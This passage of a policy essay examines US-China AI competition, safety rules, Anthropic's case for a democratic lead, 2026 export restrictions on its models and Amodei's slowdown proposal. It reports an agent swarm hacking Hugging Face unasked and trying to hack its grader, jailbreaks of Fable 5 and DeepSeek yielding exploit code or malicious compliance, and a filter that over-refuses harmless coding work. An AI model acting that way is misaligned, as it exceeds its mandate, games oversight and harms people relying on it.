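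Trump signed the order on 2 June, after a postponement of only twelve days. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reports that the government review would take up to 30 days instead of 90. So the opponents got a faster review but did not stop it. The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), still attributes America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

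The order probably would not have endangered that lead. It would have let American intelligence agencies see the most powerful models before anyone else could buy them, and given American companies time to protect their networks. Someone who cared only about American power could reasonably have supported it. Meanwhile, Kahn reports, the White House was already citing national security to stop Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. The administration was thus restricting a leading American developer while it hesitated over an order whose restrictions were voluntary.

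Trump's supporters were divided too. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies had sent him a letter that week asking him to require tests and government approval for powerful models. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones. The institute campaigns for such rules, which is a reason to treat its poll with some caution, but Bannon's letter also shows that American nationalism doesn't automatically lead to deregulation.

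### What safety testing costs

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tries to quantify the threat that safety rules pose to America's lead. He considers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. These measures would require the largest AI companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models can help with mass-casualty attacks, and tell the government if they can.

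Alexander starts his estimate with METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already do similar tests. He puts their annual budgets at about $5 million and $15 million, and allows $25 million for a company that pays higher salaries. He expects training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about 0.03% to 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of about 1%. He adds another 1% for outside safety audits and a way to verify where chips are, the demands he expects next.

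He then compares this with America's advantage in computing power, which he puts at ten to one. If training costs 2% more, the same budget buys a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times. Alexander treats a tenfold advantage in compute as a lead of one to two years. Each further tenfold increase adds a similar amount, so by his conversion a 2% loss shortens the lead by about three to six days.

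These inputs are rough. The budgets of two small non-profits show what they spend on testing today's models, and thoroughly testing a dangerous system might cost far more. The 1% figure comes from informal conversations. Still, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion much. Alexander also considers a worse case, in which ten rules each add 10%. That would double the cost of training and cut the advantage from tenfold to fivefold, which by the same conversion would erase about three-tenths of the lead. Rules on that scale could matter, but none of the bills he discusses would add nearly that much cost.

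Delay is a more serious problem than money. Alexander assumes a lead of one to two years, but the measured lead in 2026 was about three to eight months. A 90-day wait before release would use up between three-eighths and all of that lead, and even the 30 days in the signed order would use up between an eighth and a third. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who think the review worthwhile, accept that a 90-day wait is a real drawback. They also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months, enough to create a queue at the government's small testing centre.

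But delaying a model's release need not delay development. While officials examine a finished model, the company can still use it for its own research and start training the next one. Rivals do get longer to catch up with what is on sale. A rule that stopped training until a model passed its tests would set the company back much further in the race.

Alexander's estimate also doesn't cover what advocates might ask for later. He argues that those who want to halt AI altogether mostly want a treaty that includes China. That is true of the MIRI draft, but the 2023 pause letter called for the leading laboratories to stop without waiting for China. Sacks's worry that a voluntary review would become compulsory is reasonable, because governments do extend rules and nobody can calculate the burden of a law that hasn't been written. This is a good argument for writing limits into the law, as the drafters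 of the May order tried to do, but not for rejecting all rules, since any harmless rule could be followed by a harmful one.

Alexander's comparison with chip sales is more damaging to the people who warn about China. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington allowed the sales then under discussion, the ratio would fall to about two. Trump's later licences covered a different chip, the H200, so the projection doesn't measure their effect, but it gives a sense of scale. A fall from ten to two would shrink the lead far more than a fall from ten to 9.8. Sacks opposed the safety rules while helping to loosen the controls on chips.

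Sacks's support for selling chips to China is consistent with his idea of winning. He thinks America wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack", and, like Nvidia's Huang, he would rather have China depend on American chips. But if winning means global market share, a few weeks of testing should matter less than they would in a race to superintelligence. His support for chip sales is therefore still hard to reconcile with using competition from China as an argument against safety rules.

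Alexander's defence of the safety movement is awkward for anyone who rejects the dominance claim, because he presents the movement as an ally of American power to show that it isn't helping China. He argues that safety rules might help America in the race, since secure data centres keep out Chinese spies and location checks on chips would make smuggling harder. People worried about superintelligence "actually want to win the race with China", he writes, because they don't want dictators to have it. He mentions a Washington Examiner article that credits effective altruists with some of the strongest bills for keeping American AI supreme. This picture of the movement is very close to what Jacobin accuses it of. Alexander speaks for only part of the movement, however, since MIRI openly offers to give up the lead.

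### Can regulation cost a lead that matters?

*AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, makes a better case against regulation than Sacks did by telephone. It calls the race "America's to lose", argues that the country that invents and spreads AI fastest will win, and warns against heavy-handed government intervention. If that is right, the thing to measure is how quickly hospitals, factories and armed forces adopt large models, not the cost of training a few of them.

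Alexander agrees that rules can do harm by discouraging the use of AI. His example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires institutions that use AI in decisions about people to check every year for discrimination, notify those affected and hear appeals. These duties fall on thousands of schools and small businesses, some of which may give up on AI. China is already strong at applying technology in manufacturing, so America could lose ground even with better models. But this argument concerns a law against discrimination, while the safety bills apply to a few very large companies. People who use the race narrative against both kinds of law tend to blur the difference.

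Another version of the case takes the danger of AI seriously. A commentary in The Wire China describes companies telling policymakers not to risk slowing American progress, because doing so could lead to a disaster from unsafe Chinese AI. This turns a warning about existential risk into an argument against American safety rules. It would be a good argument if American companies were much more careful than Chinese ones and would stay that way without any law. The commentary disputes the first condition, objecting that policymakers hear too little about China's discussions of AI risk and its plans to regulate. The second condition is also doubtful, because a company afraid of losing a race has a reason to cut corners on safety.

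Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation* as a reply to this line of argument. He doesn't dispute that countries compete, but he questions whether giving up safety rules would bring the security that supporters of deregulation promise. He thinks their case depends on three false assumptions: that the extra speed from deregulation produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows innovation, and that the country ends up safer overall.

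On the first, he points out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He argues that it makes little sense to give up lasting protection for an advantage that disappears within months. This is persuasive if AI keeps spreading quickly and no single step is decisive. It is much weaker against someone like Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive once AI systems take over AI research. The dispute about regulation therefore depends partly on the same forecast as the dispute about racing.

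Abiri answers the second assumption by arguing that well-designed rules often help innovation, because they reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He compares AI with cars, and credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. That claim seems too strong. One of the reviews he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. This supports the view that good regulation does little harm to competitiveness, which is enough to answer most of the warnings about China, but it doesn't show that safety rules would make American AI companies faster.

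His third reply is the most important one for national security. In the near term, he argues, deregulation makes cyberattacks and machine-made disinformation easier. Later it could help small groups build biological weapons, and eventually it would push countries into using systems they can't control. An adversary can exploit the first two weaknesses without building the best model, by stealing or using an American one. The review in the May order was meant to deal with this kind of problem by repairing software before hackers had access to a stronger tool.

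Abiri finds the same reasoning in China, where fear of falling behind the United States also discourages strict rules. Each country's deregulation then gives the other a reason to deregulate. American safety rules might weaken that pressure, and Alexander suggests that they would give Chinese officials who favour caution more room to act. If China responded with similar rules, American companies would lose less ground than a calculation that considers only American rules implies. Opponents of regulation usually assume that China would carry on as before, which is the safer assumption for a rule that only Americans have to follow.

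## Anthropic's case for a democratic lead, 2024 to mid-2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also warns Washington about falling behind China. Unlike the companies that used this warning against safety rules, it mainly asks for tighter chip controls, and it supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears both losing control of AI and a Chinese lead. He has argued since 2024 that democracies must build the most powerful systems before autocracies do. This is the lead-for-safety version of the dominance claim, made by a company. Anthropic clashed with the American government twice in 2026, which provides some evidence of how it acts when its principles conflict with American power.

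### Four texts

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about what AI could do for medicine and economic growth. In a shorter part, he proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its own chip supply, build quickly, and keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that even hostile states, which would have no part in writing the terms, would eventually prefer this bargain to competing.

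The plan divided the safety movement early on. Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he called the plan "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's own security interests, and reported that others privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China".

In January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that chip controls mattered more than before, although some people had concluded from the low cost of DeepSeek's models that the controls no longer mattered. He guessed that training a model of a given ability became about four times cheaper each year, but said that companies spend the savings on stronger models instead of buying fewer chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about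 50,000, worth roughly $1 billion. Amodei thought China could hide purchases of that size but would struggle to hide purchases of $10 billion or $100 billion, so well-enforced controls could still determine who had such AI.

If China got its millions of chips, there would be a "bipolar world", in which Amodei feared China would pull ahead by putting more talent and industry into military uses. If it didn't, there would be a "unipolar world" where only the United States and its allies had these systems. They might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help to build better AI. Amodei wanted the unipolar outcome and asked Washington to ban Nvidia's H20 chip as well. The essay doesn't propose cooperation with China, although Amodei says in a footnote that China should share in the scientific and medical benefits and that the aim is to prevent it from "gaining military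 dominance". Critics can fairly call this a plan for American and allied dominance, which Amodei defends by explaining why he wants it.

A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei was harsher about China and more worried about America. He ranks the groups he fears might use AI to seize or hold power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies with strong AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He wants the United States to sell China no chips, chipmaking machines or data centres, and compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He thinks AI companies should supply the armed forces and intelligence services of democracies, but that no government should use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. He says he is sceptical of most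 international cooperation on AI, but makes an exception for biological weapons, since dictators don't want terrorists to have them either. He also hopes for a worldwide taboo on the worst AI-enabled repression.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, turned this outlook into three requests to the US government. The first is to stop China from getting advanced chips through smuggling or foreign data centres, and to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines. The second is to punish "distillation attacks", in which a developer collects a rival model's answers through thousands of fake accounts and trains its own model on them. The third is to promote American AI abroad. None of these requests would restrict an American AI developer. *2028* goes further on cooperation than Amodei's 2025 essay by supporting safety talks with Chinese experts, but it says that such talks are most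 promising when America has a large lead.

### The two scenarios

In the 2028 paper's good scenario, Washington acts on these requests. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China can't match the 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. Chinese companies sell AI only to a few autocracies. More countries side with the United States because its AI is better, and their business strengthens American companies. Washington also gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

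In the bad scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres across poorer countries and fill them with models that are cheap and good enough, which gives the Communist Party influence there. Chinese hackers get further into the infrastructure of the United States and most other countries.

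Anthropic bases its confidence in the first scenario on chips. It cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened the controls.

The safety argument is that a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments afraid to regulate. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

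These figures are a good reason to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that American companies would use a longer lead to slow down. Aschenbrenner said that the leader should use some of its lead to work on safety. In Anthropic's good scenario, by contrast, American companies keep releasing much stronger models while the lead grows. Democracies get "breathing room" to write rules, but Anthropic doesn't say which test result should make a developer stop, or how many months of the lead it would be willing to lose. Anthropic also considers only the pressure from China, though it would still be competing with OpenAI and Google if there were no Chinese companies.

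### Ding's seven objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied about two weeks later in his newsletter, ChinAI. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* lists seven assumptions that he thinks the company treats as articles of faith.

Ding first questions the date. Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper moved it to 2028. Ding says he has heard since 2017 that it is two years away. But the date slipped by only a year or so, and AI has advanced so quickly in 2026 that his joke is now less convincing. Anthropic's case also doesn't depend on an exact date. Amodei thinks China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, so the controls would have their greatest effect whether such systems arrived in 2027 or 2029.

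Ding's objection about the speed of adoption is stronger. Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten technologies with many uses and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He adds that even three OpenAI engineers who built a product entirely from AI-written code had to spend their Fridays for a time cleaning up bad output. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, delaying China by a few years is less useful, and the risk that the controls push China to build an independent chip industry matters more.

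Anthropic has one good counterexample. With access to its Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. So AI can change cybersecurity in weeks. An army would probably change more slowly, because it has to retrain people and replace equipment, while a browser company can ship a repair over the internet.

Ding also disputes the idea that China would adopt AI faster than America if its models were nearly as good. He says that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate and that China is well behind in sharing technology and staff between industry and the armed forces. His evidence on this point is better than Anthropic's, which is mainly Beijing's policies and China's large industrial base. Those show ambition and capacity, but not how many firms and offices use AI.

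Another complaint is that the paper offers a false choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. The American and Chinese industries are already mixed. The American company Perplexity, for example, lets its subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Ding also doubts that Chinese technology makes other governments repressive if they weren't already inclined that way. Amodei's own January essay covered more than two outcomes, including the dangers of a world divided among several AI-armed autocracies and of democratic governments turning AI on their own citizens. The May paper has no scenario for either danger.

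Ding partly accepts the claim that if a Chinese company had built Mythos first, the Communist Party would have been able to use it first. Chinese rules require some companies to report software flaws to the government, but he notes that the rules are vague about which companies and which flaws they cover. He also doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Amodei is less sure about this than the 2028 paper suggests, since he wrote in January that there was at least some hope of defence keeping up with attack in cybersecurity.

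Ding cites a warning that Anthropic's broad language about distillation could hurt American developers, and points out that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books. The settlement weakens Anthropic's standing to complain about copying, but it doesn't show whether Chinese developers copy American models. Anthropic cites Chinese sources who say they do, including a former ByteDance researcher. But copying doesn't explain all of their progress. In 2025 Amodei credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations".

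Ding's last objection matters most for the lead-for-safety version, because he is not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. He quotes a theoretical study by Armstrong and colleagues, in which extra competitors increase the danger when capability is low but can reduce it when capability is higher. That result concerns the number of competitors, not the size of the lead, so it supports him only loosely. He also makes the more practical argument that if future agreements are verified by chips that can report how they are being used, Beijing will have to trust the technology, and tighter chip controls make that less likely. Anthropic answers that a big lead gives America more influence over safety in China, but it gives no example of a safety concession that Beijing made because China was behind.

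Ding thinks the paper received so little public criticism partly because many people qualified to criticise it now work for Anthropic or hope to. They include former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy.

### The security dilemma

In international relations, a "security dilemma" arises when one country's defensive measures look aggressive to its rival, which responds in kind, leaving both less safe. Current Affairs accuses Amodei of a "shockingly simplistic" view of the world as good democracies against bad autocracies. Chinese leaders have no reason to share that view, and Amodei's own writing would make it hard for them to see the democracies' measures as defensive.

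In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI, which might find submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He also wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he raises the possibility that people can't accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. His earlier essay on DeepSeek argues that a temporary lead might become permanent. Amodei presents all this as defence against tyranny, and he may be right about that threat. But to a Chinese defence planner it looks like a plan to make China's nuclear weapons useless and weaken its government. The natural response is to develop AI faster, steal more American technology and trust American safety proposals less.

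Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked Amodei how export controls fit with the safety community's old warnings about racing. Amodei replied that the two "aren't really opposed", because his worry was about a race in which the United States and China are equally matched. A big enough gap would ease the pressure on the country in front but increase it on the country behind, especially if that country's leaders shared Amodei's belief that the winner's advantage might be permanent. Katzke and Futerman make a similar objection to Aschenbrenner.

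A reasonable answer to the security dilemma is that it applies only to rivals who mainly want to be safe. If the Communist Party would seek dominance through AI whatever America did, American restraint would help it. Anthropic supports this view by citing surveillance in Xinjiang, state hacking, and the Chinese army's plans for AI. This is strong evidence of repression and spying, but weaker evidence that Beijing would reject limits that also bound the United States. None of the four texts proposes testing this by offering limits on frontier development.

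### What Anthropic gains and what it has given up

All three requests in the 2028 paper would help Anthropic's business. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, action against distillation protects its main product, and government promotion abroad brings it customers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend on worldwide adoption of their best models, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). By June, Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public.

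Anthropic's warnings about open-weight models also serve its commercial interests. It says, correctly, that anyone can remove the safeguards from such a model and use it for hacking or weapons. But these models are also Anthropic's cheapest competition, and the company's bad scenario is partly about losing customers to them. The 2028 paper doesn't propose a ban on open weights, but less compute for Chinese companies would mean fewer and weaker open models.

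These gains don't show that Amodei is insincere, and decisions that cost the company money are better evidence of his motives. Amodei writes that filters against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. In September 2025 the company stopped serving firms that are more than half owned by Chinese companies, even if they operate elsewhere. Amodei has put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. That loss counts against the idea that concern about China is only a sales pitch. But it does little to test the dominance claim, because someone who wanted American primacy for its own sake would have cut off the same customers.

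Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting it on a national security blacklist, as Reuters reports in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic sued over the "supply chain risk" label. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports that dozens of scientists and researchers from OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported the company in a letter to the court. They wrote that current AI could not safely or reliably choose targets and kill without human control.

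In his January essay, Amodei had called domestic mass surveillance a "bright red line" and urged great caution with autonomous weapons, which he thought democracies might legitimately need. Anthropic then held to that position against the government whose lead it wants to protect, at the risk of losing government business just before a share sale. This is hard to reconcile with the bad-faith version. But it doesn't settle what Anthropic would do about the lead itself, because the dispute was about how soldiers and police may use existing models, and the company could refuse those uses without delaying its next model.

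### The restrictions of June 2026

In June the government used its powers over exports, which Anthropic had wanted it to use more firmly against China, to restrict the company's own products. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order to deny both to all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

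The order was an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Such a letter privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's copy, reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters, which also saw the letter, reports that he cited an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both reports fit the analysis in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in which Lutnick invoked a regulation about military intelligence but didn't explain what foreign services could do with the models.

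Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method led the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. It also says that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including much weaker ones and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did very little to keep such capabilities from a Chinese spy.

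The two sides also disagree about what happened beforehand. An administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Both accounts could be true if different offices were involved, or if the request for a pause came after 9 June. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

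The legal basis had two weaknesses. Lutnick relied partly on the military intelligence regulation, which covers particular countries, but he restricted people from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented. Lutnick also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. But someone who uses Fable over the internet receives answers, not the model, and it is doubtful that an answer is an export. The bureau had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export.

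Commerce could reply that a foreign rival with enough of the model's answers can copy it, and Anthropic's own warnings about distillation would support this argument. Harvard Law Review is unconvinced, because the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exempt the finished form of ordinary software, which experts can also reverse-engineer. In May Anthropic had complained that export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, and in June the government claimed that the same law covered remote access to Claude.

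A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), four House members from both parties had already asked Lutnick for his evidence and asked whether officials had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). S&P Global describes the outcome as a partial reversal, but Lutnick's statement of 30 June, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, withdrew the controls on both models. Fable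 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and computing power to test them.

Allied governments reacted angrily because the order treated them no differently from China. At a G7 summit in France on 17 June, Emmanuel Macron called it "in some regards strictly nationalist". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had told reporters before the summit that allies would be at fault if they accepted such dependence and failed to diversify (Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026) quotes both). Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council published *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note with proposals for European digital autonomy.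 Macron also sought a compromise, leading talks with the other leaders and Amodei about access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

Anthropic opposed the order, but said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and open legal process. On 30 June it asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. It therefore accepts in principle a limit that would bind American companies, including itself. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to fight this order, but the evidence it gave was specific enough for others to check.

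The episode is more damaging to the idea of a democratic lead. Amodei's argument depends on a coalition, yet Washington cut off France, Canada and Britain without warning, months after it had agreed to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. When access returned, American organisations got Mythos 5 first. The European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos on 1 July, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The EU had joined an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains only the week before. On this evidence, a lead for "democracies" is in practice an American lead that allies share when Washington permits. The effects version of the dominance claim would predict this outcome, even though Anthropic didn't want it.

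## The September 2026 proposal to slow AI, and Beijing's reply

In May 2026 Anthropic had not said how much of an American lead it would give up to make AI safer. Four months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set an upper limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called on the leading companies, including Anthropic, to improve their models more slowly, but not so slowly that Chinese developers would overtake them. He also asked Washington to hold China back.

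The essay appeared on 12 September, four days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where Coxon had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". The post had about 172 million views when *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced it. Coxon added that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press but expressed fear elsewhere. This is only one person's testimony, but it counts against the bad-faith version of the dominance claim, because Coxon was attacking both companies and could more easily have done so by calling their fear fake.

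Many who stayed in their jobs also wanted to slow down. Amodei links his phrase "pacing the frontier" to an open letter from laboratory employees, more than a thousand of whom had publicly asked in July for a way to slow AI. Such a letter isn't binding, but Amodei was taking up a demand that his industry's staff had already made, so the idea probably didn't begin as a policy towards China.

### Two events and three steps

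Amodei says he is writing because AI has advanced much faster since about the summer. He attributes this to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and fears that the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the grader that scored its work. Amodei thinks that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

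Both dangers arose at American companies, and Amodei says that Anthropic has had similar but milder incidents. Someone who wanted a pretext for restricting China could have started with the accusations against Chinese developers that the US government had published four days earlier.

The essay reversed Amodei's earlier position. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January he had thought it basically impossible to slow AI, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Amodei still thinks the 2023 pause letter made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in informative ways, so he believes an extra year or two of research could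 greatly reduce the risk.

Each step of Amodei's plan would bind more parties than the last, and each is further from happening. In the first, a frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the other companies. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. He warns that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and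 address the problem of verifying compliance.

When the essay came out, the plan applied only to Anthropic, which had volunteered, and required it only to let outsiders monitor it. Puel notes that no laboratory had made such a unilateral commitment before, but calls the measures modest. Evaluators can report that Anthropic is moving too fast, but the first step gives them no power to slow it down.

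### How much slower?

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down by no more than the lead American companies hold over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead.

If the American lead were six months and Chinese developers kept their pace, American companies could spread a year's work over 18 months and finish level with China. The actual gap is three to eight months, so the companies could gain at most that much extra time, which is less than the year or two Amodei wants. The rest has to come from slowing China, with or without its agreement.

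That is why Amodei's safety essay includes trade restrictions. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he wanted Washington to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines from China, stop smugglers, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He wrote that doing this well would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

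He also promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A slowdown by American companies alone would shrink that lead month by month, so the promise can hold only if China slows down too. Amodei accepts that worldwide pacing "will require cooperation with China". Until China agrees, the promise depends on the chip restrictions.

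Amodei fears a catastrophic swarm within six to 12 months, but expects the restrictions to take effect over three to five years. Chinese companies can keep training models with the chips they already have, so an American slowdown during the period he is most worried about would reduce the existing American lead.

A deliberate slowdown takes time directly from the United States' lead, so Astral Codex Ten's estimate that safety rules would shorten that lead by only days doesn't apply here. That estimate is based on how much testing adds to the cost of training.

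Bauschard accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never shows what a Chinese lead would mean. A country could have the best model and still be behind in robots, factories or drones. Amodei also writes that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". That is hard to reconcile with the start of his essay, where he describes an American company's agents attacking another company and similar trouble at Anthropic. The case for an American lead depends on American developers being safer than Chinese ones, and the two events that prompted the essay are evidence that the American developers weren't safe enough.

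### What Beijing said

On 14 September, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the essay. Guo replied that everyone should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) and Chen both report the statement. Guo does not say in either version whether AI should slow down, so the common summary that Beijing dismissed the slowdown as fearmongering goes further than Guo did.

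The Global Times was harsher. Its 13 September editorial called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI, and said the real agenda was to curb China's AI development, as The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports. A Chinese-language commentary made the same charge under a headline about America's "tech right" serving up a Cold War script. The version republished as 北京日报's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) opens by claiming that the proposal only looks like a plea against destructive competition.

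The German technology site The Decoder made the comparison before state media did. Its June article, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026), discussed an earlier essay in which Amodei imagined democracies using supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies.

A third remark, that the United States is pursuing "technological hegemony" in AI, was a commerce ministry spokesperson's response to a warning from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, which had accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Stan mistakenly presents it as the ministry's answer to Amodei, and concludes that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post like White House policy. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the spokesperson was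 responding to the warning on 9 September, three days before Amodei published his essay. The question and answer translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* confirm this, as does Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in the Global Times on 9 September.

The mix-up makes Beijing's official reply to the proposed slowdown look more hostile than it was. Still, the remark has some bearing on Anthropic, because the ministry was objecting to action against distillation, which the company had asked Washington to take in May. The ministry was not objecting to Anthropic's call for slower development.

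The Global Times also interviewed Chinese researchers, whose arguments deserve more attention than the editorial's labels, in a report carried by People's Daily Online as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology policy commentator, said Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that slowing AI worldwide needs China's cooperation while asking for restrictions on chips, computing power and models that would widen the American lead.

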